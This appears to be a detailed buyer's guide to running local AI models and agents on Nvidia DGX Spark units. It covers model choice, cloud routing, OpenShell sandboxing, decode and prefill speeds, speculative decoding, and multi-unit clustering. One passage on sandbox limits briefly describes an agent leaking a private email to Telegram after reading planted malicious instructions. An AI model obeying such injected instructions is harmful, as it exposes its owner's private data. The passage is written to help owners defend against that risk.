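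The 64GB version lacks the memory for models with roughly 80 to 200 billion parameters, which the larger version can run. Besides gpt-oss-120b, these include Laguna S 2.1, a 118-billion-parameter coding model from Poolside AI that Nvidia describes as able to work through tasks lasting hours, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion per token. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, tried two heavily compressed versions of that model on a DGX Spark, and the smaller was still 72.5GB.

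Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a previous-generation model almost fifteen times its size, on every major coding benchmark. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, which is related to SWE-bench Pro but easier, at 77.2 to 76.2. Still, the result suggests that a few months of better training can make up for having far fewer parameters.

Models of similar size also differ a lot. In Qwen's tests on SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 49.5 and Gemma 4 31B 35.7. The smallest model did best, perhaps partly because it is dense, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The 18-point gap between Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma is three times the gap between Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max on the same benchmark. For coding, choosing the right model of about 30 billion parameters can matter more than having enough memory for a much larger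 one.

Even people with 128GB may choose the smaller models. Of the models that the hardware seller Exxact tested for *Benchmarking Local AI Agents on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, Nemotron 3 Super, with 120 billion parameters, had the strongest benchmark results. But Exxact preferred the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano for running OpenClaw, a popular agent program. OpenClaw adds long instructions to every prompt, and the smaller model left more memory for them and answered quickly enough for interactive work. The same reasoning should apply to an 80-billion-parameter model on a 64GB machine, where it fits but leaves little memory for anything else.

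Someone who can wait for an answer to a difficult question may well prefer the 120-billion-parameter model, an option that the 128GB owner has and the 64GB owner doesn't.

### Where small models fall short

Limited knowledge is the most predictable weakness. A model stores facts in its parameters, so one with 27 billion has less room for obscure facts than one with a trillion. Qubrid finds that Qwen3.8-27B scores below frontier models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, and on GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science. Web search can supply a missing fact, but it helps less when the model lacks the background knowledge to search for the right thing or recognize that a source is wrong. This makes research a riskier use than coding.

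Long tasks are hard for a different reason, which is that errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has only a 37 percent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.5 percent, the chance is 61 percent. Real agents do better because they can notice mistakes and go back, but weaker models are also worse at noticing them. On NL2Repo-Bench, where the agent has to keep a whole project consistent, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 69.4 and Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.3.

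Researchers often measure this ability by how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones. It advised that either kind would do for tasks under eight hours. That limit is too high for a 64GB machine, because the strongest open models don't fit on it.

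Giving a small model many tools can also cause trouble. An agent's prompt describes every tool it may use, and the model must choose the right one and fill in the details correctly. An analyst who built a team of agents on a DGX Spark for Creative Strategies' *Why NVIDIA’s DGX Spark is the best desktop CUDA testbed* found that small models "get overwhelmed easily" when they have too many tools. The analyst solved this by giving each agent a few tools and instructions for one kind of work, and having another agent coordinate them. This is one person's experience, and newer models may handle more tools, but dividing the work this way is free to try.

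Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, sees them as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Better small models won't change this, and the newsletter's author still pays for a closed model because of it. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants an agent to sort invoices, since a local model that can do that is enough even if cloud models can do harder things. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to gain ground in this kind of repetitive automation. Buyers who want help with their hardest problems will keep wanting the newest closed model.

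### Sending the hard parts to the cloud

Nvidia's answer to these weaknesses is a router, which can divide work by difficulty as well as by privacy and send only the hard steps to a larger model, usually in the cloud. Nvidia's version, NeMo Switchyard, chooses a model for each step of an agent's work based on accuracy, speed and cost. In Nvidia's internal tests, it matched the task completion of frontier models at about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. The result is encouraging, but it measures the cost of a whole set of models, so it doesn't show how much of the work a 27-billion-parameter model could do.

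The search company Perplexity offers a version for people who don't want to set up a router. Its agent, Portable Computer, runs on the DGX Spark with a Qwen3.8-27B that Perplexity has trained further. When a task needs more research or reasoning, the agent can pass parts of it to one of more than 15 cloud models. It asks permission before it sends anything.

Routing works only if the system can detect when a step is too hard. In coding, failed tests are a clear signal to call a stronger model. There is no such signal when a research summary states something false with confidence, so the step may never be sent to the stronger model. Coding agents should therefore benefit more from routing than research agents.

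It also gives up some of the privacy that local models offer. To ask a difficult question about a confidential contract, a lawyer usually has to send the relevant parts of the contract. If those parts can't leave the lawyer's computer, the lawyer has to rely on the local model's answer. Nvidia's PAIR software keeps data in the house by sharing requests among the owner's computers on a home network. But each request still goes to a model that fits on one of those computers, so PAIR adds speed but not capability.

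Owners who are happy to use the cloud can route the hardest steps to a frontier model. It then matters less whether the local model has 30 billion parameters or 120 billion, so the 64GB version compares better with the 128GB one.

### The software that runs an agent

A model by itself only produces text. An inference server, such as Ollama or vLLM, loads the model into memory and passes it prompts. Another program, the harness, turns the model's text into actions. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools, runs whichever tool the model selects, adds the result to the prompt and repeats until the model signals that it has finished. OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are harnesses.

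Nvidia's free NemoClaw package now installs a model, a harness and a security program called OpenShell with one command. Setting these up by hand used to take experienced developers most of a day, according to Nvidia's *Run Local AI Agents with Faster Models and Multi-Node Clustering* (2026). As of June, NemoClaw's default model was Qwen3.6-35B.

OpenShell runs the agent in a sandbox, where it can reach only what the owner's policies allow. Delgado gives the example of a developer who lets a coding agent edit and test in one project folder without asking permission at every step, while the rest of the system stays off limits. Separate network policies control which outside addresses the agent can contact.

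A sandbox gives much stronger protection than an instruction in the prompt. An instruction not to open the folder with the tax returns works only as long as the model follows it. A sandbox that excludes the folder blocks any attempt to open it, which is especially useful with a small model that may lose track of its instructions during a long task.

The right policy depends on the job. One of Nvidia's ready-made NemoClaw agents reads a project folder, plans changes, and writes and reviews code with no network connection except to the local model. Another prepares a morning news digest and posts it to the messaging app Telegram, so it needs internet access. Nvidia advises new owners to start with one narrow task, such as summarizing a single file, and to check the agent's answers and tool use before letting it do more.

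Other companies have begun to adopt OpenShell. The business software company ServiceNow built its Arc desktop agent on it, and *Thin, Light and Built for Everything* (Rastogi, 2026) announced in October that Hermes Agent was adding OpenShell and Switchyard. Perplexity planned a beta for December, but only in its Windows app, which excludes the DGX Spark because the Spark runs Linux.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files and accounts an agent is allowed to use. A coding agent can still wreck the one folder it is allowed to edit, so the owner needs a backup outside the sandbox. An agent that can read email and post to Telegram could post a private email there, either by mistake or because a message it read contained malicious instructions. The owner can prevent this by removing one of the two permissions, but then the agent can't send a summary of the day's email to a phone.

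## How fast one unit runs a model

OpenZeka measured 48 tokens per second for Qwen3.8-27B on a 128GB unit, which is several times faster than most people read. But much of an agent's output is reasoning and tool commands that nobody reads, and the owner still has to wait for it. Agents also have to process long prompts before they write anything. How long a job takes therefore depends on how fast the unit processes the prompt and how fast it generates output, which have different bottlenecks.

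### Prefill and decode

A language model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes the prompt and fills the KV cache. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time. The total time is roughly:

$$\text{time} = \frac{\text{prompt tokens}}{\text{prefill speed}} + \frac{\text{reply tokens}}{\text{decode speed}}$$

Prefill is much faster per token than decode because the whole prompt is available from the start. The chip can read a block of parameters once and apply it to hundreds of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy, so speed is limited by computing power. In decode, the model can't start on a token until it has generated the previous one. Speed is then limited by memory bandwidth, because the chip has to read the active parameters (those the model uses for that token) again for every token.

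Decode uses very little of the GB10's arithmetic capacity. A model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a dense 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations per token. At 18 tokens per second, that is about a trillion operations per second, or 0.2 percent of the chip's theoretical peak of half a petaflop without sparsity.

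The GB10 has unusually little memory bandwidth for its computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* notes that its graphics processor has as many CUDA cores as the RTX 5070, a desktop graphics card whose memory delivers 672 gigabytes per second. The GB10's memory delivers 273, which the graphics processor shares with the Arm processor.

### The bandwidth ceiling

The bandwidth gives a simple upper limit on plain decoding:

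$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

Generating each token with a dense 27-billion-parameter model in NVFP4 requires reading about 15GB from memory, so the Spark's memory bandwidth of 273GB per second allows about 18 tokens per second. In *I compared three types of speculative decoding*, Okuri (2026) reached the same figure for a dense 30-billion-parameter model at exactly 4 bits per parameter and called that speed underwhelming for a lightweight model.

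A mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters reads only about 1.7GB per token, which raises the ceiling to about 160 tokens per second. Okuri ran one such model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on a 128GB unit and measured 81 tokens per second, about half the ceiling. A user in the forum thread *Help running Nemotron 3 Nano 30B-A3B-FP8 on DGX Spark (GB10)* reported that a 4-bit version of Lightning's predecessor ran at 64 tokens per second in a benchmark program and 74 in a chat window.

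Part of the shortfall comes from layers that stay at higher precision. The Nemotron 3.5 Lightning download is about 21GB, or 5.6 bits per parameter, so its real ceiling is probably closer to 130 tokens per second. The rest is probably overhead from starting many small calculations. At 81 tokens per second, each token takes 12 milliseconds, and this fixed overhead is a larger share of that time than of the 56 milliseconds a dense model needs.

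Long conversations lower the ceiling further because the chip also has to read the KV cache for every token. With 262,144 tokens of text and a 16-bit cache, the chip would have to read about 32GB per token to run Qwen3.8-27B, and the ceiling would fall from 18 tokens per second to about 8. Storing the cache at 8 bits would raise the ceiling to between 11 and 12.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding uses the idle arithmetic units. In its basic form, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the larger model checks them, as NVIDIA's *speculative decoding* guide describes. The larger model can check all the drafted tokens in one pass because, as in prefill, it already has them. The chip reads the parameters once and applies them to every drafted token.

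Suppose a reply so far ends with "the cat sat on", and the draft model proposes "the mat and". In one pass, the main model computes its own choice for each position. These choices match "the" and "mat", but the third is "because", so the server keeps the first two words and replaces "and" with "because". If each word is one token, the pass has produced three tokens instead of one. If the first word had differed, the pass would still have produced one token, the main model's own choice, and if all three had matched, it would have produced four, because the main model also computes the token after the last proposed word.

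In practice, models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the server needs a rule for when a guess counts as right. If the main model gives a guess the probability $p$ and the draft model gives it $q$, the server accepts it with probability:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the main model assigns a higher probability than the draft model does. This exactly cancels the draft model's influence on which tokens appear, so a poor draft model slows the reply without lowering its quality.

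The average number of tokens per pass is:

$$1 + a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_k$$

Here $k$ is the number of guesses and $a_i$ is the share of passes in which the server keeps guess $i$. *Benchmark Report*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, gives shares of 80, 68 and 58 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with three guesses, or an average of 3.06 tokens per pass. A guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right, so each added guess brings a smaller gain.

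OpenZeka got 48 tokens per second from Qwen3.8-27B, although the ceiling is 18 when each pass through the model produces one token. Bandwidth limits the number of passes per second, but a pass can produce several tokens if a draft model proposes them first. OpenZeka set its draft model, DFlash2, to draft eight tokens at a time. At 18 passes per second, reaching 48 tokens would take an average of about 2.7 tokens per pass. The real average was probably three or four, because actual NVFP4 files of this model are 19 to 23GB and drafting takes time, both of which reduce the number of passes per second. The test used prompts and replies of only 128 tokens each, so a long coding session would probably run somewhat slower.

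### When the gain shrinks

Speculative decoding helps most when the text is easy to predict. Nvidia tested Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a 64GB DGX Spark, with a draft model guessing three tokens per pass, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Reports Nemotron Speed Gains With DSpark on DGX Spark* (2026). On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, speed rose by 73 percent, from 73.4 to 126.9 tokens per second. On two sets of prompts from another benchmark, SpeedBench, it rose by 48 and 45 percent. Code is easier for the draft model to guess because it is full of set phrases and repeated names.

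Mixture-of-experts models also tend to gain less than dense ones. The tokens the main model checks may each need different experts, so the chip has to read more parameters than it would for a single token. This is probably the main reason Nemotron 3.5 Lightning speeds up by about half while Qwen3.8-27B reaches 2.7 times its ceiling.

The draft method also affects speed. Okuri compared the three that come with Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on four coding prompts, with replies of about 1,200 tokens and reasoning mode off. Multi-token prediction (MTP) uses an extra part built into the main model. DFlash is a separate draft model that produces a block of guesses at once, which is quick but makes it harder to fit each guess to the one before. DSpark, from Peking University and DeepSeek, adds a small step that works through the block in order. Despite its name, DSpark is unrelated to the DGX Spark, though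 Nvidia recommends it for the machine.

| Draft method | One request (tokens per second) | Eight requests, combined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 242 |
| DFlash | 95 | 269 |
| MTP | 111 | 302 |
| DSpark | 124 | 355 |

These gains apply only to decode, not prefill. Nvidia found that DSpark delayed the first token by about 2 milliseconds at most.

### Several requests at once

An inference server can generate several replies at the same time. It reads the parameters once and uses them for the next token of every reply, so total output rises even though each reply gets slower.

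In OpenZeka's test of Qwen3.8-27B, the average speed fell from 47.9 tokens per second with one request to 39.8 with two at once, 35.6 with four and 27.6 with eight. OpenZeka doesn't say whether these are speeds per request, but they almost certainly are, because the total would be unlikely to fall as requests were added. If so, eight requests together produced about 221 tokens per second, 4.6 times as many as one request alone.

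Okuri's total speed for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning without drafts rose only threefold, from 81 to 242 tokens per second, with each request getting about 31. Different replies need different experts, so requests to a mixture-of-experts model can share less of the reading of weights from memory.

With enough requests, the arithmetic units are no longer idle, and every rejected guess takes time they could have spent on another reply. The best draft length therefore falls as the number of simultaneous requests rises, according to Nvidia's introduction to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. vLLM (2026) recommends turning speculative decoding off for this model when total output matters most. Eight requests don't seem to be enough to make that worthwhile on a DGX Spark, since DSpark still raised Okuri's total by 47 percent, compared with 53 percent for a single request.

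A small office could share one machine this way. Signal65's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Case Study* (2026) tested a system that looks up company documents before it answers, using the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano. With four users, the model generated about 39 tokens per second, but the first token took 7.9 seconds. That is slow for a chat but probably acceptable for a question about a long contract. An agent that splits a job among several helpers benefits in the same way as a group of users, as long as the helpers can work at the same time.

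### Is the 64GB version as fast?

박정환 (2026) writes in *TensorRT Edge-LLM으로 DGX Spark에서 Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 실행하기* that only the memory's capacity has changed. If so, the 64GB version should match the 128GB version's prefill and decode speeds on any model that fits in both.

Nvidia's test supports this. Its 64GB unit reached 127 tokens per second on HumanEval with DSpark, and Okuri's 128GB unit reached 124 on similar coding prompts. Without drafts, the 64GB unit was about 10 percent slower, at 73 tokens per second against 81. Differences between the tests could explain that gap. Nvidia used its own TensorRT Edge-LLM software, left reasoning mode on and stopped each reply at 128 tokens, while Okuri used vLLM and allowed much longer replies.

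The numbers also make it unlikely that the 64GB version has half the bandwidth, as it would if a manufacturer had left half of the memory interface unused. At 5.6 bits each, 3 billion active parameters take up 2.1GB. At half the bandwidth, or 137GB per second, the machine could read them only 65 times per second, which would limit it to 65 tokens per second, but Nvidia measured 73 without speculative decoding.

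Nvidia appears to have published the only speeds for a 64GB unit so far. Three weeks after the 64GB version went on sale, *NVIDIA DGX Spark Review* (Frye, 2026) praised the machine's ability to run powerful models locally, but Frye probably used Nvidia's own unit, which comes only with 128GB. An independent test of the same model and software on both versions would show how their speeds compare. It would be most useful for the partner machines, because their cooling differs.

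The smaller memory can still reduce total output when many people use the machine, because new requests have to wait once the KV caches of current conversations fill the memory. In Nvidia's test, the system used at most 27.9GB, including the operating system, so a single user of this model has more than half of the 64GB to spare.

The table gives single-request decode speeds for models that fit in 64GB. It includes a more recent result from RigBase's *DGX Spark* (2026), which lists 79.4 tokens per second for Qwen4 35B-A3B at 8 bits with DFlash2 drafts, so an owner who wants more precision than 4 bits can still get a good speed from a mixture-of-experts model.

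| Model | Memory of the unit tested | Without drafts (tokens per second) | With drafts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 64GB | 73 | 105–127 | EconoTimes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 128GB | 81 | 95–124 | Okuri |
| Qwen4 35B-A3B, 8-bit | 128GB | – | 79 | RigBase |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 128GB | – | 48 | OpenZeka |

### How long a prompt takes

The forum user who tested Nemotron 3 Nano measured a prefill speed of 2,128 tokens per second on a 512-token prompt, more than 30 times the decode speed. *DGX Spark vs Mac Studio & Halo* (Dilmegani, 2025) reports a prefill speed of 1,723 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that needs the 128GB version.

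Even at these speeds, prefill can take up most of an agent's time. An agent using Nemotron 3 Nano to read a 20,000-token prompt and write a 500-token reply would spend 9.4 seconds on prefill and 7.9 on decode. Speculative decoding that made decode 1.5 times as fast would save 2.6 seconds, only 15 percent of the total. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple’s Mac Studio* found that most of the work in AgentPerf-Local, a benchmark that replays recorded agent tasks, is also processing prompts.

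Prefix caching avoids much of this work. An agent's prompt at each step is usually the previous prompt with something added, such as a tool's output. If the server keeps the KV cache from the previous step, it has to process only the new part. Adding 1,000 tokens to the 20,000-token prompt would then take about half a second instead of nearly ten. Nvidia's recommended configuration for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning includes this setting. Caching works only while the beginning of the prompt stays exactly the same, so an agent program that puts the current time in the first line would force the server to reprocess the whole prompt at every step.

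Dense models take longer to read a prompt. Qwen3.8-27B needs about nine times as much arithmetic per token as a model with 3 billion active parameters. In OpenZeka's test, the first token arrived after 0.23 seconds, but the prompt was only 128 tokens long, so the result doesn't show much about how long a large coding project would take. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is probably the better choice for an agent that reads a lot and does fairly simple work. Qwen3.8-27B makes more sense when correct code matters more than speed.

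### What software has changed since launch

Reviews from October 2025 understate the machine's current speed. ServeTheHome ran OpenAI's gpt-oss models in an untuned copy of Ollama and got about 49 tokens per second from the 20-billion-parameter version and 14.5 from the 120-billion-parameter one. The larger model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, or 2.7GB in its 4-bit format, so memory bandwidth limits it to around 100 tokens per second. Its result was so far below that limit that the bottleneck was probably software rather than memory.

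Dense models were a problem from the start for a different reason. The Tom's Hardware launch review found that the GB10 seemed to struggle with Gemma 3 27B because of the number of active parameters. Better code could speed up such models significantly only by reading fewer bytes or producing more tokens per pass.

Some early complaints were wrong. A developer called RyeCatcher wrote that inference on the machine's graphics processor was "fundamentally broken" and that Ollama was running on the main processor instead. After readers objected, the developer checked and found the graphics processor 96 percent busy. The remaining fault was with FP16, a 16-bit number format, and the developer had not tried the alternative, BF16, for inference.

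In January 2026, NVIDIA reported that changes to llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, had made mixture-of-experts models 35 percent faster on average. In June, it announced speeds up to 2.6 times as high for Qwen3.6-35B in vLLM, using the 4-bit NVFP4 format and multi-token prediction. NVIDIA didn't say what it was comparing against, so an owner who already used a 4-bit version may have seen a smaller gain. On 27 October, NVIDIA's *Edge Computing* blog listed a guide to speeding up mixture-of-experts models on the DGX Spark.

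Owners have to do some setup to get these speeds. Okuri had to change a setting before multi-token prediction would start, and OpenZeka built a special version of its server to support DFlash2. Someone who installs Ollama with the default settings may get a much lower speed from the same model. Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025) provides a script for testing speed. The script runs a model ten times on a request to summarize part of *A Tale of Two Cities*, with caching off and replies of up to 500 tokens, and measures prefill and decode separately.

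### Fine-tuning speed

Fine-tuning is slower than prefill because the machine has to calculate corrections as well as predictions. Signal65 trained a LoRA adapter for Nemotron 3 Nano at about 425 tokens per second and finished 500 steps in about 45 minutes, processing a little over a million tokens, or roughly ten novels' worth of text. A small team could run a much longer job overnight and use the machine to answer questions again in the morning.

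Nvidia's launch figures for training look far better, but at least one is hard to believe. Nvidia reported a peak of 82,739 tokens per second when fully training a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so this speed would require about 1.5 petaflops, more than the machine's advertised peak of 1 petaflop at FP4. The count may include padding, the blank tokens that software adds to short examples so that all are the same length.

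### Power use

The power supply limits the machine's draw to 240 watts. The GB10 draws at most 140 watts, so a unit that runs a model without using the fast network ports probably stays well below the limit. Decode may draw less power than prefill because most of the arithmetic units are idle until data arrives.

Even at the full 240 watts, the unit uses little energy per token. Writing a million tokens with Qwen3.8-27B at 48 tokens per second takes 5.8 hours and at most 1.4 kilowatt-hours, about what a 2,000-watt heater uses in 42 minutes. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, handling eight requests at once with DSpark, would write a million tokens in 47 minutes and use at most 0.19 kilowatt-hours.

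## Connecting two or more units

Nvidia says two connected 64GB units provide 128GB of memory, support models of up to 200 billion parameters and have twice the memory bandwidth of one machine. The memory and bandwidth totals are correct, but the memory is in two separate pools. Neither chip can read the other's memory at anything near the 273 gigabytes per second at which it reads its own, so the software has to divide a model between the units and have each work almost entirely from its own part.

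The 200-billion figure is as optimistic as the 100-billion one for a single unit. Each unit runs its own operating system, which leaves perhaps 106 to 114GB across the pair for the model and its cache, and a 200-billion-parameter model would probably need more. A pair can realistically hold models of up to about 160 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-120b and others of around 120 billion that don't fit on a single 64GB unit.

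### The cable and the link

The ConnectX-7 network card has two sockets on the back of the machine for QSFP cables, which normally connect servers and switches in data centers. Connecting two units takes one cable. The cables Nvidia approves are 40 to 50 centimeters long, so the machines have to be side by side or stacked.

A user in the forum thread *Confusion surrounding the QSFP ports and bandwidth* puts the speed over a single cable at 24 to 25 gigabytes per second, so owners can expect nearly all of the advertised 200 gigabits per second.

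A second cable between the same two units doesn't raise the speed to 400 gigabits per second. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Networking* explains that the network card connects to the GB10 through two internal links, each four PCIe lanes wide. Each link can carry at most about 128 gigabits per second, so one cable uses most of their combined capacity. The two links also make manual setup confusing, because Linux shows each socket as two network connections and software must use both to get full speed.

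The card supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which moves data from one unit's memory to the other's without the main processors copying it. This keeps delays short, and OpenZeka's *Building a High-Speed AI Cluster with 4 DGX Spark Systems* measured them at 1 to 3 microseconds.

### What Nvidia's software sets up

Nvidia Sync is an app that runs on the owner's laptop or desktop and manages DGX Sparks over the network. Its Cluster Assistant sets up the connections between units, which otherwise takes scripts and terminal commands. According to NVIDIA's *Cluster Assistant for Configuring a Multi-Node DGX Spark Cluster*, the assistant first checks that each machine is a GB10 computer with recent enough system software and that the owner has administrator rights. It then detects the cables, assigns network addresses and tests whether each link reaches at least 184 gigabits per second.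 Finally, it creates the keys that let the units log in to each other without a password.

That version of the assistant did not start a model, so owners had to follow a separate guide to do that. NVIDIA's newer *Configure a Multi-Node DGX Spark Cluster* also covers Model Launcher, a part of Sync that runs a model on the finished cluster. To add another unit later, the owner has to delete the cluster in Sync and create it again.

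Nvidia's setup guide covers 64GB and 128GB units, and it also applies to partner systems because they contain the GB10. The guide doesn't describe mixing the two sizes. A program that splits a model equally between units would gain little from a mixed pair, since the 64GB unit would limit the size of both shares.

### Two ways to split a model

The simpler method, called pipeline parallelism, divides a model by layers. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, so one unit could hold layers 1 to 32 and the other could hold layers 33 to 64. For each token, the first unit runs its layers and sends the result to the second, which runs the rest.

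Splitting a model's layers between two units doubles the memory but doesn't make a single reply faster. Each token has to pass through the first unit and then the second before work on the next token can start. If each half takes 28 milliseconds, a token still takes 56. The method works better with several replies in progress, because each unit can work on a different one.

Tensor parallelism divides every layer instead. Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying a table of parameters, $W$, by a list of numbers, $x$, that represents the current token. If each unit holds half of the table and the matching half of the list, the calculation becomes:

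$$Wx = W_1x_1 + W_2x_2$$

One unit computes $W_1x_1$ while the other computes $W_2x_2$. Each reads only half of the parameters, so in principle the reading takes half as long. The units then swap and add their partial results, a step called an all-reduce. Both need the sum before they can continue.

A layer has two main blocks, attention and a feed-forward network, and each ends with an all-reduce. StorageReview's *NVIDIA DGX Spark Cluster Review* calculates that an 80-layer model therefore needs 160 exchanges per token, compared with one for a layer split.

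### Why 25 gigabytes per second is enough

The link between units has less than a tenth of the bandwidth of a unit's own memory. If one unit had to fetch the other's half of Qwen3.8-27B over the link, moving that 7.6GB would take 0.3 seconds per token, making the pair far slower than a single unit.

With tensor parallelism, the parameters never cross the link. Only partial results do, and these are small. Qwen3.8-27B represents a token inside the model as 5,120 numbers, which take 10,240 bytes at 16 bits each. With two exchanges in each of 64 layers, the data sent in each direction is:

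$$128 \times 10{,}240\ \text{bytes} \approx 1.3\ \text{MB per token}$$

At 25 gigabytes per second, that takes about 0.05 milliseconds. Doubling the speed of the cable would save almost nothing.

The delay before each exchange matters much more, because each token requires 128 exchanges and computation stops for every one. A delay of 1 to 3 microseconds per exchange adds 0.1 to 0.4 milliseconds per token. Over Wi-Fi with a 2-millisecond delay, the same exchanges would add a quarter of a second.

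Prefill is different because the units exchange results for the whole prompt at once. Nvidia tested Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model with 80 layers and an internal width of 8,192, on a prompt of about 32,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the exchanges come to about 86GB, which takes 3.4 seconds to send. Nvidia reported that the first token arrived after 33.4 seconds on one unit and 21.4 seconds on two. A perfect split would have taken 16.7 seconds, so sending the data could account for most of the 4.7-second difference.

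### How much faster two units are

Nvidia says two connected units run Qwen3.8-27B up to 1.7 times as fast as one. The times below illustrate that speedup using the bandwidth ceiling. They assume a 15GB model and memory running at full speed, and Nvidia didn't publish them.

| | Time per token |
|---|---|
| One unit | 56 ms |
| Two units, perfect split | 28 ms |
| Two units, 1.7 times as fast as one | 33 ms |
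| Implied overhead | 5 ms |

Spread over 128 exchanges, 5 milliseconds is about 40 microseconds each, many times the network delay OpenZeka measured. The rest presumably goes to software that prepares each exchange, to one unit waiting for the other, and to small calculations that don't split evenly between the units. Better software can reduce all of these, and in September NVIDIA announced improvements to vLLM that made two-unit clusters up to 1.4 times as fast.

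Actual times are longer because the model files are larger than 15GB. NVIDIA (2026) measured about 12 tokens per second, or 83 milliseconds per token, for this model on one unit, apparently without speculative decoding. A 1.7-times speedup would cut this to about 49 milliseconds, including about 7 milliseconds of overhead.

Independent measurements make the 1.7 figure plausible. StorageReview ran Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits on pairs of 128GB units. Like Qwen3.8-27B, that model is dense, and its 16GB size is close to what the formula gives for Qwen3.8-27B. With one request, tensor parallelism produced 23.2 tokens per second and a layer split produced 13.4, a ratio of 1.73. The layer split is a fair stand-in for a single unit because it doesn't speed up a single request.

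Larger dense models can gain more. In Nvidia's Llama 3.3 70B test, the time per token during decode fell from 269 milliseconds on one unit to 133 on two and 72 on four. A few milliseconds of overhead hardly matter when each token takes that long. For a 1,000-token reply, the total wait, including the prompt, drops from about five minutes on one unit to two and a half on two and one and a half on four.

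Mixture-of-experts models gain less from tensor parallelism because they read fewer parameters per token, so there is less reading time to save. StorageReview measured gpt-oss-120b at 39.6 tokens per second with tensor parallelism and 28.8 with a layer split, a speedup of only 1.37 times. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning might not gain at all. Its 3 billion active parameters take about 8 milliseconds to read on one unit, so a perfect split across two would save 4 milliseconds, and an overhead similar to Qwen3.8-27B's would cancel that saving.

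A simpler option for a small model is to run a complete copy on each of the two units. Each reply takes as long as it would on one unit, but the pair can handle twice as many requests, and the copies don't need to exchange data.

With many users and a large model, a layer split can be faster than tensor parallelism. At 128 simultaneous requests, StorageReview got 555 tokens per second in total from gpt-oss-120b with a layer split, against 252 with tensor parallelism. For Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts and replies of equal length, the layer split became faster only at 64 requests. One person using a few agents is therefore usually better off with tensor parallelism, which Nvidia's guides also use.

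Two connected 128GB units can run much larger models, but their speed depends heavily on the software. Classmethod's *Tried running DeepSeek V4 Flash-0731 at 284B on two DGX Spark units* reports 76 tokens per second, up from 55 on the same machines less than two months earlier, though both the model release and the software had changed. A post on Nvidia's developer forum describes a much slower setup, which split the layers of the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra across two units and generated about 5 tokens per second. It processed prompts at about 120 tokens per second, so a 20,000-token prompt would take nearly three minutes.

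### Two 64GB units or one 128GB unit

Two 64GB units cost at least $9,998, plus a cable. One 128GB unit costs $6,950 now that memory is scarce. The pair costs $3,048 (44 percent) more for the same nominal memory, but it has twice the computing power and total memory bandwidth.

The single 128GB unit is the better purchase for someone who mainly wants to run a model of around 120 billion parameters. Most current models of that size are mixture-of-experts models, which gain least from a second unit. The single unit also has slightly more usable memory, because it runs only one operating system, and it doesn't have to run the model across a cable. It leaves more room to expand memory, since adding a second 128GB unit later gives 256GB.

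Two 64GB units make more sense when speed matters more than model size. For a programmer who uses Qwen3.8-27B all day, the pair costs 44 percent more than the 128GB unit and could be up to 70 percent faster. Two people can also use the units separately and connect them only when they need a larger model. Pairing also speeds up fine-tuning if the model fits on each unit. NVIDIA found that three units trained a 4-billion-parameter model three times as fast as one, and two should be nearly twice as fast.

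Someone who already owns a 64GB unit can add a second for $4,999 or replace it with a 128GB unit for $6,950 minus the old one's resale price. Replacing it is cheaper if the old one sells for more than $1,951. It probably would with memory this expensive, so the reason to add a second unit is the extra speed.

### Do four units need a switch?

Nvidia's pages give conflicting information about whether four units need a network switch, a box that connects several machines to one another. Delgado wrote on 1 December that owners can connect up to four directly with cables. Nvidia's product page and the instructions for Sync both say that four need a switch, and the instructions limit direct connections to two or three units.

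A buyer planning four units should budget for a switch, because each unit has only two sockets. Three cables can join three units in a ring, with each unit connected directly to the other two. In a ring of four, each unit has no direct connection to the one opposite. Standard software still tries to connect every pair, and the forum post *6-Node DGX Spark Ring Topology* describes how this stopped a model from starting on a larger ring.

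Special software can still connect four units in a ring. In *GLM 5.2 on 4x GB10s*, a user whose switch was on back order wrote an experimental program for a ring and ran the very large GLM-5.2 model at 19 to 20 tokens per second. In an October article on clusters, Nvidia calls rings a cost-effective way to run models on four units. Delgado probably had this arrangement in mind, but Sync won't set it up.

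The switch has to provide 200 gigabits per second to each unit, for a total of 0.8 terabits per second with four units and 1.6 with eight. It must also support RoCE v2, the form of RDMA that runs over Ethernet.

The prices below leave out cables and switches.

| Units | With 64GB each | With 128GB each | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
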